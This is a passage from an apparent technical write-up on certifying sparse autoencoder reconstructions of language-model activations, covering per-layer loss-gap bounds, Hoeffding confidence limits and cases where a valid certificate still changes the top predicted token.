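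Layers 4 and 16 cannot pass the test with any amount of text, because their limits stay above 16.97. Reconstructions of later layers were closer to the original activations, and the network's steps after those layers also amplified the errors less. The layer mattered much less in GPT-2 Small. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest features at each position, even for autoencoders that may have been trained with a different rule, which may explain some of the poor results.

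A limit on ε alone would be easier to interpret. With 10,000 passages, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true gap at layer 30 below about 1.12 bits, with 95% confidence. This limit also covers only average loss, and the model can have a similar loss while predicting different tokens. At layer 20, the reconstruction can have a valid certificate even though it changes the model's most likely token nearly two-thirds of the time.
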